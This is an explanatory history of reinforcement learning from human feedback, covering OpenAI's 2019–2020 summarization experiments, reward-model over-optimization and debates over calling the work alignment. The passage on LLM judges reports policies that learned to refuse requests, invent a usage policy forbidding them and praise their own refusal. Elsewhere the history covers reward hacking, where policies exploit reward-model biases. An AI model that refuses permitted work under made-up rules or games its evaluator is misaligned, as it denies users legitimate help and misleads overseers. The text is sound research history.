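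The researchers decided to collect labels in batches from then on. Labelers would judge a large batch of outputs without a tight deadline, the reward model would train on their labels, and the policy would train against the frozen reward model. The cycle would then repeat with outputs from the new policy. They also suggested asking labelers to describe what was wrong with a summary instead of ranking it against others, since two people who disagree about the worst fault may still agree that both faults are real. In the follow-up, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's researchers monitored how often labelers agreed with them and checked that the policy wasn't just copying.

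### What later developers kept

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has trained many open models, writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (last updated in November 2026) that much of the field's vocabulary comes from the 2019 paper. He says most developers still train on comparisons and use numerical ratings mainly as extra information.

Batched collection also became normal. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, says that Anthropic retrained its reward models and policies roughly once a week in 2022 with fresh human feedback. Lambert describes contracts in which a labeling company delivers comparisons every week for about six weeks, and developers often discard much of the early data because its quality is poor. Developers still want comparisons between outputs of a recent version of their own model, but they don't expect them within half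 an hour.

Some developers have gone back to offline data. In 2023, researchers introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Solving this formula for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi/\rho)$ plus a term that is the same for every output to a given prompt. The policy's probabilities can therefore stand in for the reward, so developers can train the policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model or PPO. Lambert writes that several studies have found DPO slightly worse than reinforcement learning, but that developers use it widely because it is much simpler.

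Lambert found that, as of 2026, most systems whose reward is a learned model of human preferences still used the KL penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives nearly the same formula as the 2019 paper, though training now often starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that some ways of estimating the penalty in code push training in a slightly wrong direction, which can make it unstable or cause it to collapse.

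Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty so that the policy can move far from where it started during long training runs. They need the penalty less because they often use verifiable rewards.

The 2019 problem remains when no program can check the answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small language models to imitate the scores of a larger one, then used them as judges to train other models. They left out the KL penalty because adding it hadn't improved the results. When the judges reasoned before giving a score, the models trained with them also got very high marks from the larger model. The researchers read the outputs and found that these models had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and add a note saying the refusal was appropriate. On a public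 test of creative writing, with a different AI model as the judge, one of them beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

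## The 2020 experiment with summaries

After Irving left, Christiano's Reflection team at OpenAI returned to summarization, the task on which labelers and researchers had disagreed most. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the team trained new models to summarize Reddit posts. In 61% of comparisons, labelers preferred the summaries of the team's 1.3-billion-parameter model to those written by Reddit users. For a model about ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the Reddit users, the figure was 43%.

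### Working with the labelers

The 2019 policy had learned to copy whole sentences because labelers liked copied sentences more than the researchers did. For the 2020 experiment, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors through the freelancing platform Upwork and two labeling companies. It paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, so they had no reason to hurry.

The researchers first compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements with a few labelers before writing instructions for everyone else. New labelers went through paid training, in which they sometimes learned right away which summary the researchers had picked and why. Labelers did not continue if they were too slow or disagreed with the researchers too often. The others could ask questions in a shared chat room, and some had video calls with the researchers about cases they disagreed on.

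The new instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance, starting with whether the summary captured the essence of the post. The 2019 instructions for Reddit posts had named only one fault. Labelers also had to write down what they understood from each summary before they saw the post. This exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed, because someone who has just read a post can easily fill in what a vague summary leaves out.

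Labelers now compared two summaries at a time. They agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons (±2 points), while researchers agreed with each other on 73% (±4 points). Random guessing would produce 50% agreement. Labelers thus predicted a researcher's choice about as well as another researcher did, which was far better than in 2019.

These figures come from comparisons between outputs of a supervised model. When both summaries came from the same reinforcement learning policy, they were harder to tell apart, and researchers agreed only about 65% of the time. When they discussed a comparison, they agreed about 95% of the time. Much of the disagreement may therefore have come from details that one of them had missed, though some researchers may also have just given way in discussion.

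The team could supervise labelers closely because it had switched to collecting labels in batches, so nobody had to return a judgment within half an hour. The team trained each new reward model on all the labels collected so far. It also repeated one kind of comparison in most batches to check whether labelers' standards were drifting, and found that the standards stayed about the same.

### A supervised start and larger models

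The team used a public collection of about 3 million Reddit posts with their authors' "TL;DR" summaries. It removed duplicates, posts on topics such as suicide, and forums that a general reader couldn't follow. It kept only posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, to limit the effect of length on people's judgments. This left 123,169 posts, about two thirds of them about relationships.

The researchers chose Reddit posts over news articles because copying the first few sentences makes a very good summary of a news article but a poor one of a Reddit post. A policy that learned to copy would therefore do badly on Reddit.

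The main 2019 policies had started from plain GPT-2. The new ones started from GPT-3-style models with 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters, already fine-tuned with supervised learning on the Reddit summaries. They could therefore write reasonable summaries before reinforcement learning began, and the KL penalty now kept each policy close to its supervised model. The reward model also started from a supervised model. Reinforcement learning requires posts but no human-written summaries, so the team could use a larger set of 287,790 posts for this stage.

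The team also changed how it used PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO needs a value function, which estimates how much reward the policy will get for the summary it is writing. PPO makes a finished summary more likely if it scores higher than the estimate and less likely if it scores lower. In 2019, the policy and the value function shared one network, so early corrections to the estimates could damage the policy's ability to write. In 2020, the team used separate networks and started the value function as a copy of the reward model. This worked clearly better but used more memory.

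Training the 6.7-billion-parameter policy took about 320 GPU-days, the equivalent of 32 graphics processors running for ten days. Labelers spent thousands of hours on the comparisons. The team published 64,832 of them, along with the code for running its smaller models.

### How good the summaries were

The 6.7-billion-parameter policy did better than the smaller one, and labelers preferred its summaries to the Reddit users' about 70% of the time. But labelers liked longer summaries, and the policy had learned to use nearly all the space it was allowed. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts each choice from which policies wrote the summaries and the ratio of the summaries' lengths. When they set the lengths equal in this model, the 70% fell to about 65%. Length also explained about a third of the policy's lead over a supervised model of the same size.

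Labelers also scored summaries from 1 to 7. They gave the 6.7-billion-parameter policy a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of that size and 23% for the Reddit users. The policy improved most on coverage, or how much of the important information its summaries included, though it still sometimes got facts wrong. OpenAI cautioned that the policy had probably not reached human level, because many of the Reddit summaries weren't very good. Rohin Shah made the same point in *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020), a discussion of the paper on LessWrong.

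This time, training did not lead to wholesale copying. The researchers measured the share of neighboring word pairs in a summary that appear in the same order in the post. For the larger policy, that share fell from 49% in the supervised model it started from to 46%. For the smaller policy, it rose slightly, from 49% to 53%.

The team then had the Reddit models summarize news articles, without any further training:

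| Source of the news summary | Average length in characters | Average score (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |
| T5, a larger Google model fine-tuned on news summaries | 316 | 5.92 |
| Human-written summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
| 6.7-billion model, supervised on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| 6.7-billion policy, human feedback on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7-billion model, supervised on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |

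The policy had never received feedback on a news summary, yet it summarized news almost as well as a model of the same size that had trained on such summaries. After correcting for length, OpenAI rated its summaries above the human-written ones. That correction requires a large extrapolation, since the policy's summaries were little more than half as long.

As in 2019, labelers preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written summary, and this time the researchers looked into why. They read the 20 cases, out of 143, in which labelers had rated the copied sentences at least 3 points higher. In 13 of these, the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. The human-written summaries were highlights from the news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. The researchers concluded that the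 labelers had judged reasonably. The 2019 labelers had worked with the same kind of news summaries, so their preference for copied sentences there may have been more sensible than the researchers thought at the time.

### Training too hard against the reward model

When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model preferred the original 97% of the time. On news articles, it agreed with labelers about as often as they agreed with each other. ROUGE, an automated measure based on shared words, agreed with labelers 57% of the time on outputs of the supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on outputs of the human feedback policy.

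The reward models had also learned some biases. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the larger model was less likely than people to rate the new version higher. The smaller model favored summaries that asked for advice. Researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for help, and the model rated the longer version higher about two thirds of the time.

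To see how much such flaws mattered, the researchers trained several policies against an earlier version of the smaller reward model, varying only $\beta$, the weight of the KL penalty. A weight of 0.10 gave a KL divergence of 3.8, 0.07 gave 9.4, and 0.05 gave 19. They measured how often the reward model predicted that people would prefer each policy's summaries to the human-written ones, and compared that with how often labelers actually did.

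Light training against the reward model produced summaries that people liked more. As the policies moved further from the starting model, people's preference for the summaries fell short of what the reward model predicted, and then dropped. Eventually, people tended to prefer the summaries that the reward model scored lower. The best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the human-written ones.

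The paper prints samples from a policy that had reached a KL divergence of 250 from the supervised model. In a 48-token summary, that makes each token about 180 times as likely, on average, as under the supervised model. The figure is about 1.5 for the final 1.3-billion-parameter policy, which had a divergence of 18. One of the over-optimized summaries begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair". A reader can still tell roughly what each post was about, but nearly all the summaries use the same odd phrases and end with a rude demand for change and a plea for help. The pleas seem to reflect the same bias towards requests for advice, which the reward model could easily have picked up because most of the posts ask for advice.

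Ibarz and colleagues had seen the same failure in Atari games, where they could detect it by checking the real score. Summaries had no such score, so people had to judge the output of every policy along the curve.

### Later measurements of over-optimization

Measuring such curves with people is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label comparisons, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then trained policies against the smaller models. They could then score any policy with the gold model, without paying people to judge it.

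They tested two ways of using a reward model. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the original policy writes $n$ outputs and the reward model picks one, with no further training of the policy. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

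where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. Suppose $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$ for best-of-$n$. The score then rises to 1.25 at $d = 2.5$, and is back to zero at $d = 5$, so all of the improvement is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then checked that it held up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. Larger policies did not over-optimize more. Surprisingly, the KL penalty did not raise the gold score that a policy reached at a given distance from its starting point. It only made the policy stop sooner, so ending training early would have worked as well. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

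Their formula also gives a reason to collect comparisons in batches. If a policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, the final score is $b\,d \log k$ higher than with a single round. This assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same from round to round, which they had not tested.

The gold model doesn't reproduce human labeling errors, such as mistaking a hand that only appears to grasp an object for one that does. The curves therefore measure how far a reward model departs from its labels, but not any errors in the labels themselves.

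Removing the reward model doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4 as the judge. The formula used for reinforcement learning also fitted these results well. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

A more recent question is how many comparisons a developer needs in order to train harder safely. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an answer from a simplified model and then tested it with up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

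$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The limit on how far the policy should move therefore grows roughly in proportion to $\log M$. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which permits twice the divergence but increases the gain by only about 41%. If this also holds for human labels, buying more comparisons makes hard training safer only very slowly.

Over-optimization was still an open problem in late 2026. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) cites examples from training on human feedback, AI judges and grading rubrics. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists repetitive, wordy and stylistically exaggerated outputs as typical symptoms. The summary about the landlord fits that description fairly well.

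### The comparison nobody ran

The supervised model, which won 43% of its comparisons, imitated Reddit users' quick summaries of their own posts. The policy, which won 61%, started from the same kind of imitation but then learned from trained, paid labelers. Part of its advantage may therefore have come from better human data rather than from training on comparisons.

To separate the two, the researchers would have had to pay the same labelers to write good summaries for the same number of hours, and then fine-tune a model on those summaries. They acknowledged that they had not done this because it was too expensive. The paper therefore shows only that their whole procedure beats imitating Reddit users, which is a weaker result than showing that comparisons beat demonstrations.

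OpenAI ran a version of this test a year later, in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). The project applied the 2018 idea of splitting up a task. A model summarized short passages of a novel, then summarized those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. For the short passages, the same labelers wrote summaries, which served as demonstrations, and compared summaries. A model trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. A model trained on 10,000 of each clearly beat one trained on 20,000 demonstrations. Labelers also took a third as long to make a comparison as to write a demonstration.

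This result supports the 2020 team's decision to rely on comparisons, at least once a developer has several thousand demonstrations. But it comes from one task and one size of model, and the best models' summaries of whole books were still much worse than people's.

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) divided fixed budgets of up to 20,000 examples between demonstrations and comparisons on four tasks, using DPO instead of reinforcement learning. Below 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With larger budgets, a higher proportion of comparisons worked better. On three of the tasks, including summarization, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked as well as training on 20,000, three quarters of them demonstrations. Using no demonstrations hurt performance, especially in mathematics, where the untrained model often gave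 an answer without any steps and comparisons alone did not teach it the right format.

Their summarization test used the published 2020 comparisons, but its demonstrations were again the Reddit users' own summaries, so it has the same weakness as the original experiment. The consistent results on the other tasks are more informative.

### Which part did the work?

In the LessWrong discussion, the blogger nostalgebraist raised a different objection, that the paper combined two largely unrelated ideas. One was to collect people's preferences and train a model to predict them. The other was to use reinforcement learning to make a language model maximize a score for a whole passage. Each could be used without the other, since the score doesn't have to come from people and predicting preferences doesn't require reinforcement learning. The good results didn't show which idea was responsible for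 them.

Nostalgebraist suspected that the reward model worked well but doubted that reinforcement learning was the right way to use it. Reinforcement learning is expensive to run and often unstable, and ordinary next-token training had been good enough to produce GPT-3. Many mistakes are also easy to locate. If a model writes that Paris is the capital of Canada, a person could mark the word "Canada" as wrong. The 2020 method instead turns that objection into a judgment of the whole text, and the policy then has to learn which word caused it.

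One reader replied that training on marked words would still be a form of reinforcement learning, in which each word gets its own reward immediately. Nostalgebraist agreed that some versions would be, but thought they were very different from giving a single reward at the end. Another reader, who had tried the 2019 method on music and found it frustrating, thought the larger models were the main improvement, because they could learn people's tastes from fewer examples.

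In an appendix to the paper, the researchers compared their policies with best-of-$n$ sampling from the supervised model, which involves no reinforcement learning. When the two reached the same average reward, labelers judged their summaries to be about equally good. This is some evidence for nostalgebraist's view that much of the improvement came from the reward model. Reinforcement learning still has a practical advantage, since the trained policy writes one summary where best-of-$n$ may have to write hundreds.

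Later work, including DPO, also showed that models could learn from human feedback without reinforcement learning. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), people wrote comments on 100 summaries, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on versions revised to follow the comments. Evaluators preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time, with a margin of error of 5 points.

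Nostalgebraist also worried that the same labelers had both trained the policy and judged it, a practice Ziegler and colleagues had called "perilous". The 2020 team had a partial answer, because its labelers now agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. That check would have revealed the problem in the 2019 experiment, but it shows only that the labelers shared the standard the researchers had taught them.

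### Who decides what a good summary is

The researchers defined their goal as producing the best possible summaries "according to our judgments", but people sometimes disagreed for good reasons. In one post, a woman whose mother had left when she was 14 was nervous about shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. One summary covered both this worry and her trouble with her bridesmaids, but wrongly claimed that she doubted whether to try on dresses at all. The other was accurate but mentioned only that she might cry and offend her future mother-in-law. Four labelers chose the first and three chose the second.

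More training can make a policy better at satisfying one side of such a disagreement, but it can't settle which side is right. OpenAI wrote that learning from human feedback is "not a method for determining what the desired model behavior should be". Researchers could reasonably set the standard for summaries of Reddit posts. OpenAI wrote that for more contested tasks, the people a model affects should help define good behavior, and developers should hire some of them as labelers. Of the 21 labelers who answered a voluntary survey for the 2020 project, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, and about 85% had a university degree.

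## Why it was presented as alignment research and not as product work

OpenAI's 2020 summarization model wrote better summaries than earlier models, and a company can sell better summaries, but the researchers presented the project as a step towards making AI systems do what people want. At about the same time, other groups were training models on human feedback for translation, dialogue and summarization, and they presented their results as progress on those tasks.

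### From "safety" to "alignment"

The two laboratories changed their vocabulary between 2017 and 2020. This table counts the words formed from "safe" and from "align" (including "misalignment") in the main text of each paper and announcement, leaving out the titles of other works:

| Text | "Safe" words | "Align" words |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 paper | 0 | 1 |
| 2017 announcement, OpenAI | 5 | 1 (in its everyday sense) |
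| 2017 announcement, DeepMind | 3 | 0 |
| 2019 paper | 3 | 0 |
| 2019 announcement | 5 | 0 |
| 2020 paper | 3 | 9 |
| 2020 announcement | 1 | 4 |

In 2017 the researchers discussed safety mostly in the announcements. OpenAI began its post by describing the method as part of "building safe AI systems". In the paper, Christiano and colleagues began by noting that reinforcement learning had succeeded mainly on tasks with a well-specified reward. Overcoming this limit, they wrote, would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL". They mentioned "misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems" in a single sentence, with references to Bostrom, Russell and *Concrete Problems*. They returned to the subject only at the end, where they hoped that powerful systems would serve "complex human values rather than low-complexity goals". The rest of the paper reads as work on extending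 reinforcement learning to more tasks.

The word "align" came from people who worried about highly capable AI. Soares and Fallenstein used it in 2014. Taylor and colleagues (2016) wrote about techniques for aligning machine-learning systems "with their designers' intentions", and cited Christiano's concern that such techniques might not keep up as the systems became more intelligent.

Christiano preferred "control", which was Bostrom's word, and called his blog "AI control". In *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"* (2016), he treated the three terms as increasingly specific. Safety covered all the risks from AI, control meant getting AI systems to attempt the right thing, and alignment meant working out how to build systems that share human values. He switched to "alignment" in 2017, after Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute started an email discussion about the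 terms with about a dozen people who often used them. Christiano had no strong feelings about the word and went along with the others.

In April 2018 he published his narrow definition, by which an aligned AI system tries to do what its operator wants, even if it fails. He gave the example of an assistant who believes that their employer likes apples and buys some, when the employer prefers oranges. By his definition the assistant is aligned, because they are trying to get what the employer wants.

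Later that year, Leike and colleagues made "agent alignment" the main term for their research plan at DeepMind. They asked, "How can we create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions?" By this definition the assistant has failed, since the employer wanted oranges. The difference affects whether a better product counts as better alignment. An assistant who learns more about the employer's taste in fruit becomes more competent by Christiano's definition and more aligned by Leike's.

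Leike and colleagues also applied the word to ordinary measures of quality. They considered BLEU, an automated score for translations, not aligned with what people intend, because systems that optimize it directly produce degenerate results.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about alignment, objected that Christiano's narrow definition moved urgent problems, such as how to help people understand their own values, out of "alignment" and made them seem less important. Christiano agreed that nobody should use a definition to decide which research deserves priority. But the objection suggests that by 2018, calling a problem "alignment" already implied that it was important.

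OpenAI's researchers used the word in two senses in 2020. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* first described a "misalignment" between the supervised fine-tuning objective, which is to make human-written text likely, and the goal of writing good summaries. One cause is that the objective treats important and unimportant errors alike. Suppose a human-written summary includes the sentence "My sister sold my car." If the model gives "sister" a probability of 10% because it gives "brother" a higher one, the loss for that word is $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.3$. If it gives "car" a probability of 10% because it gives "vehicle" a higher one, the loss is also 2.3, but only the first mistake would mislead a reader.

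Later in the introduction, the researchers wrote that their methods were partly motivated by a worry about the more distant future, the "misalignment of AI systems with what humans want them to do". "Misalignment" now covered both a summarizer that confuses a sister with a brother and a powerful machine with the wrong goal. The researchers argued that a made-up fact in a summary is easy to spot and does little harm, but that more powerful systems doing more important work would make subtler and more dangerous mistakes.

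The team's description changed too. The 2020 paper calls it the Reflection team. That autumn, Christiano advertised jobs on a team that "works on aligning GPT-3", and in December 2021 Filan introduced him as the former head of OpenAI's "language model alignment team".

### Two motives in the same papers

Ziegler and colleagues explained two reasons for the 2019 project, calling learning from human judgments of language "important both from a capability and safety perspective".

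The capability reason starts from a weakness of supervised training. A model learns to continue text that people wrote, but when it writes, it has to continue its own text. One odd sentence can put it in a situation that did not occur in training, and such errors have more chances to build up in a long conversation. Reinforcement learning can correct these mistakes because it trains the model on its own outputs. But it needs a reward, and automated measures such as ROUGE are poor rewards. Dialogue is especially hard to score automatically, because it is difficult to define what a conversation should achieve without input from the person taking part in it.

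The safety reason was that amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling all require people and AI systems to talk to each other. In the announcement, OpenAI added that a learned reward can represent criteria such as "don't lie" during training. Customers would presumably also prefer a model that doesn't lie, so OpenAI could also have given this as a product reason.

OpenAI gave a similar mix of reasons in 2020. It introduced the research as "part of our work on safety" and said that aligning models with people's goals would be very important as the models became more powerful. It also said that in the short term, it wanted to find out whether human feedback could "improve performance on useful tasks".

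The paper's section on broader impacts is just as open about the method's commercial uses. The researchers called their techniques "generic" and said that developers could use them for any task where people can judge the output. They hoped that recommendation systems, which can end up promoting click-bait, would serve people better if they learned directly from human preferences. They also warned that someone could use the same techniques to train a model to manipulate people, and that more capable AI could put many people out of work.

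### The same method without the label

Researchers had been training systems to learn rewards from human feedback for years before the safety teams began. In 2009, W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published TAMER. In this method, a person watches a system act and gives it positive or negative feedback, and the system learns to predict that feedback. Christiano and colleagues noted that TAMER also learns a reward function, but that its tasks were much simpler and a system could learn them fairly quickly.

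Two projects from 2012 came closer to the 2017 method. In one, Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli proposed showing people pairs of short clips and asking which was better. Christiano and colleagues closely followed this way of collecting feedback. But Wilson's team assumed that the reward measured how close a system came to some unknown ideal policy, and they tested the idea with simulated answers.

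Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag learned a reward from preferences and then trained a system on it. Christiano and colleagues described this as "the same basic approach" as their own. The earlier system handled small problems, such as movements with four degrees of freedom, and its reward was a weighted sum of features programmers had chosen by hand. People also had to compare whole attempts. Christiano's team used short clips instead, which let them collect about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times the human time.

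The titles of these earlier papers are about shaping agents and learning policies from preferences, and none mentions safety. Christiano and colleagues described their main contribution as scaling the approach to deep neural networks and much more complex behavior.

Researchers in language technology were working on similar ideas. A month after the OpenAI and DeepMind paper, Khanh Nguyen, Hal Daumé III and Jordan Boyd-Graber published *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2017). They called reinforcement learning the "*de facto* standard" for learning from human ratings, and their examples included voice control for robots and virtual assistants. This seems to conflict with Christiano's memory that most machine-learning researchers thought human evaluations were too expensive. But Nguyen and colleagues simulated the ratings in their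 own experiments, adding errors like those people make, so cost may still have been an obstacle for large neural networks.

A year later, Julia Kreutzer, Joshua Uyheng and Stefan Riezler learned a reward from real human judgments of translations and trained a translation system on it. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), they studied how consistent people's ratings are and whether a system can learn from them.

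In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues trained chatbots on the way people reacted to them. Over several months, people chatted online with more than 40 models. The researchers computed rewards from signs such as how positive people's messages were, how much they typed and how long they kept chatting. They didn't ask anyone to pick the better reply, because they thought asking for explicit ratings wouldn't scale.

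They had no reward model trained on comparisons, but they did have the penalty that OpenAI later used. If $p$ is the original chatbot, $q$ is the trained one and $r$ is the reward, they maximized

$$\mathbb{E}_q[r]/c - D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the two. Multiplying everything by the constant $c$ doesn't change which chatbot comes out best, and gives $\mathbb{E}_q[r] - c\,D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$. This is the average of OpenAI's 2019 formula, with $c$ in place of $\beta$. Ziegler and colleagues said that they were following Jaques.

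The reasons for the penalty were similar too. A chatbot that learns from a fixed set of conversations can't try anything new, so it tends to overestimate the value of replies it has little data about. DeepMind's researchers had given much the same explanation for the endless rally in Pong, which they called reward hacking. Jaques and colleagues, whose stated aim was better conversation, treated overestimation as a technical problem in reinforcement learning. They wrote about checking that a system is "safe and appropriate for humans" before releasing it, but they meant this in the ordinary sense and did not mention alignment.

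The closest match was *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), by Böhm, Gao and colleagues, a group led from Darmstadt in Germany. They learned a reward from human ratings of summaries and used it to train summarizers by reinforcement learning. Their paper appeared in the same month as OpenAI's GPT-2 paper and used news articles from the same collection.

They started with 2,500 summaries of 500 articles, each summary rated by five people. They tested twelve automated measures, including several versions of ROUGE, and found that more than half of the summaries that scored well on each measure were not good according to the raters. They then trained one version of a reward model to predict the ratings and another to predict which of two summaries had the higher rating. The second version used the same formula that Christiano and colleagues had used for video clips, and it generally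 worked better. Human judges preferred the resulting summaries to those of the best supervised systems and of systems trained on ROUGE.

Böhm and colleagues said they wanted summaries that were more "human-appealing". Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI said they wanted to move safety techniques closer to machines that talk to people. Comparing the two projects, they said that Böhm's team had studied its policy and reward model in more detail, while they were interested in human feedback more generally and at a larger scale. This difference in scope wouldn't by itself make one project safety research and the other not.

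In 2020, OpenAI's researchers traced their reward modeling to "learning to rank", a commercial technique for ordering search results by people's ratings or by which links they click.

The method alone therefore can't explain the alignment label. The label may have come from the researchers' purpose, the lack of a product, their teams' job, or a wish to give ordinary improvements a safety justification. The dates help distinguish these explanations.

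### A long-term purpose

The best evidence that the work had a safety purpose was written before the experiments, and includes Christiano's posts from around 2015 and *Concrete Problems*, which he and Amodei co-wrote. In the 2018 proposals, human comparisons were a first step towards overseeing harder tasks.

The team's plans in the autumn of 2020 fit this history. Christiano wrote that about 20% of its work went to applying basic alignment methods to OpenAI's commercial service. Another 60% went to tasks too hard for people to evaluate directly, such as summarizing more text than a labeler has time to read. The remaining 20% included conceptual research and experiments with debates between people. A team that cared only about products would have had little reason to study human debates, although a better summarizer of long texts could become a product.

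The safety purpose also explains why the work was so useful. Leike and colleagues wanted training for alignment to have no disadvantage in cost or performance, because developers would otherwise have an incentive to build unaligned systems. Christiano had asked for the same thing in his January 2017 slides. Both teams were looking for a method that developers would want to use even apart from safety. They also had ordinary office work in mind, and Leike and colleagues listed ordering food, answering emails and running a business among the tasks for their agents.

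This evidence comes mainly from the people who led the work, and they had reason to describe it favorably. We can also learn little from it about what their co-authors wanted. But Christiano and Amodei wrote much of it before anyone had made money from human feedback, so they can't have invented the alignment purpose later to defend a successful product.

### Hardly anything to sell

In June 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit without a commercial product, and simulated backflips had no commercial value. In March 2019 it set up a company that could take outside investment and give investors a limited return, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. When the GPT-2 experiment came out in September, OpenAI had a financial reason to develop useful models, but it still had no service to improve. It launched its first commercial product in June 2020, an API that let other companies pay to use its language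 models, including GPT-3.

DeepMind had belonged to Google since 2014, so its researchers could work on Google's products and operations. They had helped cut the cost of cooling Google's data centers, and in late 2017 Google began using their speech technology in its voice assistant. The safety team's work on Atari games had little to do with either. Leike and colleagues wrote in 2017 that telling AI systems what people want was becoming more important as the systems took on real-world problems. But they said their method would have to work with less human feedback before anyone could apply it to such problems.

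The teams had no product, so nobody described the early experiments as product work. But that doesn't explain why the teams called them safety work, since university researchers had no product either and called their work translation, dialogue or summarization.

The lack of a product also does not explain the label in 2020. OpenAI published its summarization results in September, about three months after launching the API, and the researchers used "aligning" and "misalignment" more than ever. If they had called their work safety research only because they had nothing to sell, they should have used the label less once OpenAI had a product.

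Christiano's job advertisement that autumn combined the two purposes. He wrote that GPT-3's misalignment "matters to OpenAI's bottom line" because a service that tried to help its users would be much better than one that tried to predict the next word of text from the internet. He saw this commercial importance as an advantage for the team, which now had real problems to work on and money to hire more people. He also wrote that the work was "not meant to be a warm-up problem" and that success would directly reduce the existential risk from AI.

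### What a safety team calls its work

Teams usually describe their work in terms of the job they were set up to do. OpenAI called its 2017 post "representative of the work done by OpenAI's safety team" and used it to recruit. The team had only two members, so it had good reason to show that safety researchers could build things.

If recruitment affected the wording, the word "safety" should appear most where possible recruits would read it. That was the case in 2017, when OpenAI used "safe" or "safety" five times in a short announcement and the researchers used neither word in the main text of a much longer paper. The researchers had to persuade conference reviewers who might not have cared about long-term risks, whereas the announcement was also meant for readers concerned about those risks.

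Recruitment is a weaker explanation for 2020. OpenAI again ended its announcement by saying that it was hiring, but this time the researchers used the language of alignment more often in the paper than in the announcement. They seem to have wanted to influence other researchers as well as hire them. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, they hoped that their results would motivate people in machine learning "to pay closer attention to how their training loss affects the model behavior". The word "misalignment" suited this aim because a specialist in summarization could recognize the problem without believing in dangerous superintelligence.

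The two summarization papers of September 2019 come closest to a controlled comparison. Both teams learned a reward from human judgments and used it to train a summarizer. Böhm's co-authors worked in language-processing groups and wrote about better summaries, while Ziegler's team included Amodei, Christiano and Irving and wrote about capability and safety. This difference could mean that a team's job determines whether its work is called alignment research, but it could equally well mean that the teams had different purposes. Christiano and Irving had chosen to work on safety, so their purpose and their team's job were largely the same.

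The label also had some support from outside the team. Christiano reported in 2020 that Yudkowsky had described the summarization results as "directly, straight-up relevant to real alignment problems". Yudkowsky had no stake in OpenAI's products and was one of the harshest critics of its approach. Christiano added that Yudkowsky still considered the team "pretty doomed" and believed it had moved the hardest problems into the vaguest part of its plan.

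### A safety reason for improving products

A more critical explanation is that the label gave people who worried about AI a reason to improve commercial models. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made a similar argument in a 2023 exchange with Christiano. He thought RLHF was responsible for most of the enormous success that OpenAI had just had with its chatbot ChatGPT. He said he had been telling people for two years that such research was removing an obstacle to selling AI. That claim had been the main point of disagreement about whether the research was good or bad.

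Habryka also objected to the argument that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway. He recalled that people doing the work had told him it might well not happen without them. If that was true, he argued, they could take credit for its safety benefits but were also responsible for its commercial effects.

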